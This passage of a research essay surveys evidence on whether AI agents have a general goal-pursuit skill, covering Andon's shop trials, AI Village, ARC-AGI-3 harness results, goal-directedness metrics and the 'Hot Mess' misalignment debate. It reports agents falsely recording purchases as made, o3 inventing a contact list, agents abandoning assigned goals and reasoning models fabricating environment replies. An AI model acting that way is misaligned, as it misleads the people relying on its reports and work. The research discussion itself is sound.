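By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson, who sells this kind of system, was claiming that people couldn't do much better than the AI at running the vending machine. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a less successful trial, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. This is mostly a failure of support, in keeping track of the current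 state, and the rush order was a crude but successful recovery.

Agents have done worse at running larger businesses. In April 2026 Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff, but got employees' schedules wrong and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

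Andon's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. According to Willison (2026), its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. Mona adjusted to each obstacle but had a poor grasp of what a kitchen can do. Those who think steering skill is general can blame missing knowledge, but a good planner would have asked the baristas before ordering.

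### AI Village

AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest, gives agents a wider range of goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. From April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals that took between 20 and 80 hours each, according to AI Village's review of the year. They raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park, with help from human visitors to the chat. After AI Digest closed the chat to people, the agents recruited 39 participants for an experiment but failed to include a control group.

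Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in an online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the misclicks in its notes as software faults, so it took each new misclick for another fault, and it eventually published a plea for help as a "trapped AI". Although a failure in a supporting ability, clicking accurately, caused the original problem, sticking to the wrong diagnosis for two weeks was a failure of steering.

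OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and they all lost more than eight hours. The invented list was a failure of support, but the agents could have tried to open the file before building their plans around it. o3 and GPT-5 also set aside their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, in some cases for weeks. The agents' results alone can't show whether they steered poorly toward the assigned goal or persistently toward a different one.

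Memory causes some of the failures. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that the harness prompts each agent to write down what it wants to remember after every 40 actions, then restarts it with only those notes. Agents sometimes stop mentioning their Twitter account in the notes and never post again. Because the agent chooses what to write, poor memory and poor steering are hard to separate here too.

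The newer models did better. GPT-5.2 didn't drop its goals or invent resources, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed eight chess games and made eight exhibits for a digital museum, and in the same amount of time Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 games and made 18 exhibits. But AI Village found that the late-2025 models often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. That is a weakness in steering, since no supporting ability determines what an agent should try next.

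AI Village calls its results existence proofs because it runs only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. To check whether the harness was limiting the agents, AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different general-purpose harness for four months and saw no major difference. The Village's harness may still be weaker than one built for a single kind of task.

The results from 2026 are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a clean-up of a Bronx park that collected 180 gallons of rubbish, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an AI-written summary that may contain errors. But AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that when the agents repeated the charity goal, the stronger models raised less than their predecessors had. Some of them spent time on social networks for AI agents, where their conversations were mostly circular. People in the chat had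 helped in 2025, so the drop doesn't show that the newer models are worse at fundraising, but it does suggest that some of the earlier success came from their help.

### Learning a game without instructions

Running a shop requires knowledge of customers, suppliers and the law. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that require almost none of this knowledge. The foundation keeps most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. One of the games is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only coloured shapes.

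The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that the games depend only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. They also required that each game be new and that a player pressing random buttons solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The games wait for the player's move, so quick reactions don't matter.

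Guessing the aim isn't steering in the narrow sense, so a low score can reflect a wrong guess instead of bad planning.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a model completes, it receives roughly

(*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that finishes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The final score is the average over all games, with a limit on the extra credit for beating people.

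The foundation set the baseline by having ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the testers who finished it. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten had solved completely, so its claim that humans solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

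When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A player who finished only the easy opening level of each five-level game at human speed would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, but it scored near zero on games that people usually finish in about eight minutes.

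The foundation took this as support for something close to the separate-skills view. It argued that reasoning models can automate work only in domains they know well and where their answers could be checked exactly during training, and that human reasoning has no such limit.

A Duke University team built a harness that let a model run code to search its own history of moves. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation had asked for harnesses aimed at three other games, so the gain probably didn't come from a ready-made solution. The harness seems instead to have fixed a problem with the model's memory, which was enough for one game but not the other.

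### One model, two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard harness, which discarded information in two ways. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories (which it calls compaction) instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

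OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the ARC Prize Foundation then ran both kinds of harness itself on GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on private games at each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
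| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. The 99.9% score comes from a different test, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

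The provider's harness gives the model memory by carrying its reasoning from one action to the next and compressing long histories. Judging by OpenAI's description, the harness contains nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT. It therefore differs from a harness that plans moves for the model, although ARC Prize can't see what the stored reasoning contains.

On one reading, the gap arises because the standard harness kept discarding what Astra had worked out, even though Astra could already steer through unfamiliar games. People who took the test could remember what they had just thought. The table fits this reading well. With memory, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and even a model that did no extra reasoning scored 34 points more than the same model at maximum effort without memory. Astra with memory also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

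On the other reading, the gap shows a limit in steering skill. The standard harness lets a model write any notes it likes and passes them on to the next turn. Deciding what to write down is part of handling a long task, so a system with strong steering skill should have kept what it needed. ARC Prize says a future general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. It partly made up for the missing memory, since its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, but it still missed more than a third of the possible score.

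The support reading seems stronger on whether Astra can steer in a new domain, because a score of 99.9% requires good steering however the memory works. The other reading matters for the stronger version of the single-core view, in which a good core makes up for weak supports. Astra made up for only some of the weakness. But OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Astra may have had little practice relying on notes.

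Astra's behaviour also gives some direct evidence about planning. In a third harness, which let it run its own code, Astra wrote programs for the maze game that found routes, predicted the patrols' movements and checked those predictions against what happened. This is much closer to Beth studying a map than to Alice memorising turns, although the tools account for some of the success.

These games are still not a clean test of generality. The foundation believes that developers' training covered its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not, and anyone can generate thousands of practice games that resemble the 25 public ones. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games different from the public ones and harder. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that this kind of game was new to it.

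ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the median attempt by a person lasted 7.4 minutes. An agent that does well on them might still lose track of a café's orders over several weeks as staff, suppliers and customers keep changing the situation.

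## Can the pursuit of a goal be measured apart from other abilities?

An agent that harms a café's business by losing track of orders may be unable to keep accurate records, or it may be able to but not make the effort. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how well the agent keeps records when that is its only job with how well it keeps them while running the café. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison with towers of blocks.

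One definition of goal-directedness is a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By this definition, a weak model can score highly if it makes full use of what it has.

### A score that allows for ability

The formula is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (attainable return − random return).

The return is the result on the task, such as the height of a tower. The actual return is the model's average, and the random return is the average for a player who chooses at random. The attainable return is the average we'd expect if the model made full use of the abilities it showed in separate tests. A model that makes full use of them scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

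Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so a random choice averages 16 cm. Model A measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.5. Model B measures badly and would average only 17.0 cm if it fully used its abilities. Its towers also average 16.9 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16) / (17.0 − 16) = 0.9. The two models build equally tall towers on average, but model A achieves only half of the improvement over random choice that its abilities allow.

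### Four tasks with blocks

Everitt and colleagues used a version of Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, in which blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. In some tasks the model doesn't know the heights and has to measure them. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model can take as many readings as it likes. A model that took one reading of each block would put blocks of 8 cm and 9 cm in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With nine readings of each, it would do so less than 1% of the time. A model that is pursuing the goal should therefore keep measuring.

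| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible, and state the answer | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
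| Plan and execute | Choose the two towers and then build them, in an environment that sometimes disrupts the work | The three above, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Choose and build the two towers without knowing the heights | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of coming with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

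To estimate the attainable return for information gathering, the researchers first asked each model to measure a single block and recorded the error in the height it reported. A simulation then took the true block heights from a real run, added a recorded error to each, and chose the two blocks that now looked tallest. The true height of that tower was one estimate of what the model could have achieved. They averaged the estimates from 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

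The simulation for the two-tower task works the same way. It draws as many arrangements as the model listed in a separate test and adds the model's typical errors in calculating their heights. It then picks the arrangement that looks best given those errors and moves as many blocks as the model tends to misplace when choosing. Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so a model that lists them all and adds the heights correctly should find the best one.

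In March and April 2025, the researchers tested three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two Anthropic models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They ran each model 30 times on every task and every separate ability test, with three, four and five blocks.

### Most models did less than they could

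No model appeared to make full use of its abilities on the information-gathering task or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the data can't rule out full use. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

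In the plan-and-execute task, a model's goal-directedness score differed from its performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built towers about as well in the full task as in the separate building test, so their goal-directedness scores were very high. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models in the full task, which lowered their scores.

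Models often do worse as the text they have to read gets longer, and the full tasks produce more text than the separate tests. To check whether this explained the weaker performance on the full tasks, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the main exception. So for most of these models, text length wasn't the main problem.

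Adding encouragement ("really go for it") to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the information-gathering task improved its results, and adding discouragement ("your answer doesn't matter, so why bother") made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its abilities allowed. This was one model on one task, so other models may respond differently.

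### Is goal-directedness a property of the model?

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property of a model. They also tried two other measures. One was the height of the tower a model built from 15 blocks when the tower kept falling down and the model could either give up or start again. The other was the number of readings a model took when its only job was to measure a block.

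Both measures ranked the models in much the same order as before, except that the falling-tower results didn't match that order for the three Gemini models among the eight tested. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also an exception on the number of readings. The researchers warn that weaker models sometimes take more readings because they are stuck in a loop, which isn't persistence in any useful sense.

If the finding holds up, it slightly favours the single-core view, since a model's tendency to use its abilities fully would carry over between tasks. But every task took place in the same blocks environment, and the combined task includes parts of the other three. A habit of taking one reading per block would therefore lower a model's scores on two of the four tasks. Someone who believes in separate skills would also expect consistency within one domain. Everitt and colleagues say they would ideally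 test hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

The models are also old. The researchers tried reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Reasoning models later did best on planning puzzles and unfamiliar games, so the experiment provides little evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

The score also leaves out part of steering, so it comes closer to measuring diligence than steering skill. The formula counts thinking of possible arrangements as an ability, although considering possible plans is part of steering. A model that could think of only one arrangement, a poor one, and stated it correctly would get full marks for goal-directedness.

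A model can also score lower because of poor planning, if it has all the abilities a task needs but doesn't see how to combine them. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but on the three tasks with two towers, every model needed a hint that its first arrangement might not be the best one.

Two other choices could make models look more goal-directed than they are. If a model is careless in the separate tests too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. They also excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Getting stuck in a loop is one way of failing to pursue a goal, so leaving those runs out probably makes the smaller models' scores too high.

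### Which goal is the model pursuing?

The formula only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing a different goal quite well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main example is a mouse in a maze with some cheese. The mouse's goal could be to eat that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it feeling hungry. Its path through the maze may be the same in all three cases. Researchers who score the mouse's goal-directedness have to choose one description of the goal, and the score depends on their choice.

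They also show that the score is meaningless for some goals. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is trying its best. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could, in theory, handle cases where an agent lacks the ability to reach its goal.

Their objection is strongest against attempts to discover what an agent wants. Everitt and colleagues set the goal themselves and score it with a number, so their score has a clear meaning. It measures how far the model uses its abilities for the tester's purpose. But a low score could mean either that the model pursues that purpose weakly or that it is trying hard to finish quickly.

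Goal pursuit may not be a single thing either. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) divides it into four capabilities:

- goal formation, which turns the overall aim into the right next target
- state construction, which gathers and combines the information the goal requires
- goal stability, which keeps the overall aim in place when an obstacle or a complicated subtask comes up
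- verification, which checks the result properly instead of relying on a partial sign of success

Gemini 1.5 Pro failed at state construction when it took single readings. When Claudius announced an end to discounts and then offered them again, the problem may have been goal stability. One overall score would hide this difference. If some models are weak at state construction and others at goal stability, goal pursuit would itself have a jagged profile. The researchers based their list of four capabilities on how agents behave, and meant it for comparing agents across training conditions and domains, so it doesn't show that models have four separate mechanisms.

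### A later experiment in mazes

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Everitt and colleagues' test on the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has open weights and is small compared with the leading systems. The model had to move one step at a time through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It saw the whole maze as text at every step, so it needed little memory and did not have to explore.

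One study compared each step a language model took through a maze with the best possible step. The model chose worse steps as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on familiar layouts.

They then added a key and a locked door on the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted steps were towards the key. It seems to have learned that keys are worth having, and this association sometimes overrode the plan. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of these attempts.

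Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from the activity of the model's network. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and a plan several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned about a move, its network held less information about the maze's layout and more about the next step.

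This technique could help separate steering from supporting abilities. A model that walks into a wall missing from its internal map has misread the maze and may still have chosen its route sensibly, but if the wall is on the map, the choice was bad. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, and Arghal and colleagues note that differences in capability confound behavioural measures. They avoided partly visible mazes because language models, including leading ones, did badly in them and kept retracing their steps.

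### Simple tests of persistence and adaptability

Another approach is to look for basic abilities that many long tasks depend on. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, suggest three: persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote simple tests of these abilities, which a program can generate in any number, and checked whether the scores predicted how well agents do on SWE-bench. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a program's code and a description of a real problem with it, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. (*PACE* (2026), a later proposal for a cheap substitute for agent tests, also covers a version of SWE-bench.)

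A simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds. The single-core view predicts roughly this result, since it holds that a short test of adapting to change and a long session of fixing software draw on the same skill.

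The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it may rest on very few models. Brown and colleagues don't give the number in their abstract. With five models, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to nearly 1, and with 20 models, from about 0.88 to 0.98. The researchers call their results preliminary, say their predictions of SWE-bench scores have large error bars, and want to test more models. They also tried several tests, and the highest of several correlations tends to be partly luck.

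A bigger problem would remain however many models were tested. Some models are better than others at almost everything, because their developers used more computing power, more data and newer methods. This alone makes scores on unrelated tests go up together. Similarly, children's reading scores rise with their shoe sizes because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

Suppose a model's score on each test is its overall quality plus a separate skill for that test, and the separate skills are unrelated to each other. If overall quality has nine times the variance of each separate skill, scores on any two tests will have a correlation of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The correlation would be the same whether overall quality was a general steering skill or the result of a budget that paid for better training in every domain.

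Comparing models of about the same overall quality would be more informative. In the example above, the correlation between tests would fall to zero among such models. If adaptability scores still predicted SWE-bench scores, both tests would have to depend on something more specific than overall quality.

SWE-bench scores are also less reliable than they were. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using a checked version of the benchmark because its problems had increasingly leaked into training data. If newer models have seen more of the answers, their SWE-bench scores will rise along with anything else that newer models do better.

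### Consistent and inconsistent errors

How a model fails may show something its average score doesn't. A model that makes the same mistake every time may lack some knowledge or be aiming at the wrong target, while one that fails differently each time can't be following any fixed plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts.

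They give a model the same question at least 30 times. The total error then splits into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

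The table shows the calculation for a question with four options, where A is correct. It uses squared distances between the model's answers and the right one, which is one of three versions that the researchers tried. (All three gave similar results.)

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
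| A 70% of the time, and B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.8 |

The model in the bottom row has the smallest total error but the highest error-incoherence. A reliable model can therefore have high error-incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes.

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety.

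Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same science question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same happened on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by the number of actions the agent took.

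In the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions, where error-incoherence fell with size. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size at every difficulty level.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks imitated the program better, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned which point to move towards before they learned to keep moving towards it reliably over many steps. The experiment compares aiming and steering directly, but only in a toy problem with a single goal.

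### What critics said

The paper's title refers to a 2023 proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, that more intelligent systems tend to be more of a "hot mess". *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes his suggestion that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Everitt and colleagues' score can be read as an attempt to measure something like that fraction.

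Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has very high error-incoherence, even though it is rarely wrong and could be extremely good at reaching its targets. He adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

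In the discussion that followed, a co-author of the paper accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He thinks a model with mostly random errors is safer, because if it pursues an unintended goal, it won't pursue the same one every time.

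Agents could be getting less coherent even as METR's time horizons keep growing, though some readers also found this implausible. If a model's bias² falls from 0.12 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.48 to 0.18, its total error drops by two-thirds, from 0.60 to 0.20, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The model has become much better at reaching its target, but a larger share of its remaining error is random.

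RobertM's other objection matters more for measuring steering. He argues that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a tendency to do the wrong thing. A model that always picks B on a chemistry question has probably learned some chemistry wrongly, and it would be strange to call this pursuit of the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues try to remove the effect of lacking an ability by testing abilities separately. Hägele and colleagues don't, so their split can't separate steering from other abilities, at least on questions that mostly test knowledge.

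*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link with reasoning length. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can be found for almost any option. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. This objection works well for multiple-choice tests but less well for SWE-bench, which has no options to choose from. On SWE-bench, though, an agent might take more actions because something has already gone wrong, which could also explain the link.

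### Does inconsistency count against a stable steering skill?

Steering includes getting back on course, so a system with a stable steering skill should keep its errors from building up. Suppose an agent drifts off course at each step by a random amount with a variance of 1. If it never corrects itself, the variance after 100 steps is 100. If it removes half of its remaining deviation at every step, the variance never goes above about 1.33, however long the task is. We'd expect an agent that corrects itself too little to become more inconsistent on longer tasks.

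When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers from the model in the table's bottom row would cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and its total error from 0.60 to 0.24. But an agent that has already ordered 120 eggs can't average over four attempts. It has to notice the mistake and fix it. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers suspect that models with more room to reason are better at catching their own errors.

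When a model succeeds at a task on some attempts and fails on others, this also suggests that it has the abilities the task requires but applies them unreliably. GPT-5's mixed results on some of METR's tasks fit this pattern.

The link between length and inconsistency appeared in science questions, programming and safety questions, so the unreliability could be a weakness in one general skill. A simpler explanation is that language models usually choose each word partly at random, and small random differences can add up over a long output in any domain. To show that the shared weakness lies in steering, researchers would have to disturb agents partway through tasks in several domains and measure how well they recover. They would also need to check that the agents noticed the disturbance and had the knowledge to repair it.

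## Where does the unevenness come from, and does training in one domain help in others?

A model's abilities come from training, so researchers can look there for the source of its unevenness. Knowing why a model is good at programming and poor at business strategy won't settle whether it has one steering skill or many, because several proposed causes fit both views. Transfer experiments, in which researchers train a model in one domain and test it in another, come closer to settling the question because the single-core and separate-skills views predict different results.

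### What developers can check automatically

The most common explanation for the unevenness is that some tasks have verifiable rewards and others don't. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a network can become extremely good at anything it can practise, which requires being able to start again, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

Competition mathematics meets all three. A program can check the model's answer against the known one in a fraction of a second, so a developer can have the model try a problem hundreds of times. Business strategy meets none, because a company can't replay the last two years with a different plan and learns slowly how its plan worked. Luck and competitors also affect the outcome, so even a good year is weak evidence for the plan.

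Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, also uses business strategy as an example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Another of her examples is arranging a child's summer camps, which isn't intellectually difficult but has no obvious automatic score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei expects the same pattern because tasks with easily checked answers are much easier to train on.

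These arguments are based on how training works, and the experimental evidence for them is thinner. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the training recipe fixed and varied both the prompts and the kind of reward. On open-ended tasks, models trained with an automatic checker stopped improving early, whatever prompts they were trained on. Further gains required a reward model, a second network that grades answers, and were larger when the prompts were more open-ended. This supports Karpathy's explanation for the low points of the profile, though the models only gave single answers and didn't use long reasoning.

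Benchmarks can also make a model's strengths look more important than they are. In a December 2025 passage that Hsu (2025) reproduces, Karpathy points out that benchmark answers can almost always be checked automatically. Developers can therefore build practice tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which raises the model's scores in the areas they cover.

The separate-skills view predicts a profile with peaks where the checkers are. On the single-core view, years of practice at debugging should have improved steering in every domain, including business strategy, if more slowly there. A defender of the single-core view can reply that models also lack much of the information they need for strategy. Toner notes that a developer can paste a whole program into a model's input, because it is only text. A colleague who manages her centre's finances has to know which guidance documents are out of date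 and whom to ask for an exception, and nobody has written that down. Programming offers both practice and nearly complete information, so comparing it with strategy can't separate their effects.

### What the training text made common

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, and this affects which tasks it does well. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. For example, it was better at converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than at applying a similar formula with unfamiliar numbers.

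McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and wrote less reasoning, when the correct answer was a more probable string of text. The effect of familiar wording has shrunk further since then, at least in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer puzzles when the names were random.

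A cipher takes careful execution but very little steering, so these results mostly concern supporting abilities. Both views are consistent with such abilities depending on the training text. The decline in the effect is harder to interpret, because models may be replacing memorised patterns with general procedures, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of a strengthening core, or developers may have trained them on more of the rare cases.

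### How the information reaches the model

A model receives text as tokens, so a word like "strawberry" arrives as a few numbered pieces, and the model must have learned which letters each piece contains. A question about the letters in a word can therefore be harder for a model than a question about its meaning. Maps and boards written as text pose a similar problem, because positions next to each other on a grid may be far apart in the text.

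Showing a model the same game in a different format can greatly change its results. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three formats of Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores nine floors, gathers resources and fights. Sol earned 0.3% of the maximum reward with the game's own text descriptions, 3.7% with pictures, and 11.4% with a grid of text symbols and a legend. The grid also gave the best results for two smaller GPT-5.6 models. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the rules and the available choices were identical, so the format caused the difference.

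These results favour the single-core view's explanation of particular failures, because changing a support revealed steering ability that the text descriptions had hidden. They don't show that the ability is general, and 11.4% is still a low score.

### Missing memory and learning on the job

An employee who starts badly usually improves over months, while a finished language model's weights don't change as people use it. The model can carry a lesson from one day to the next only through notes or a record of past work. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the phrase "continual learning" because all learning is continual, and he says it is strange that the field needs a special term.

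In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel connects the uneven profile to companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this advance training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills by themselves while working. Developers pay for it, which suggests they don't expect practice at programming to give a model these skills. But someone who thinks steering relies on a single core skill would also expect a model to need training in how Excel works.

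It isn't clear whether learning on the job counts as a supporting ability. Remembering a supplier's name seems like one. But Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging a system's generality by how much it can learn, and by that standard a model that never improves at a job would have a weakness in the core skill.

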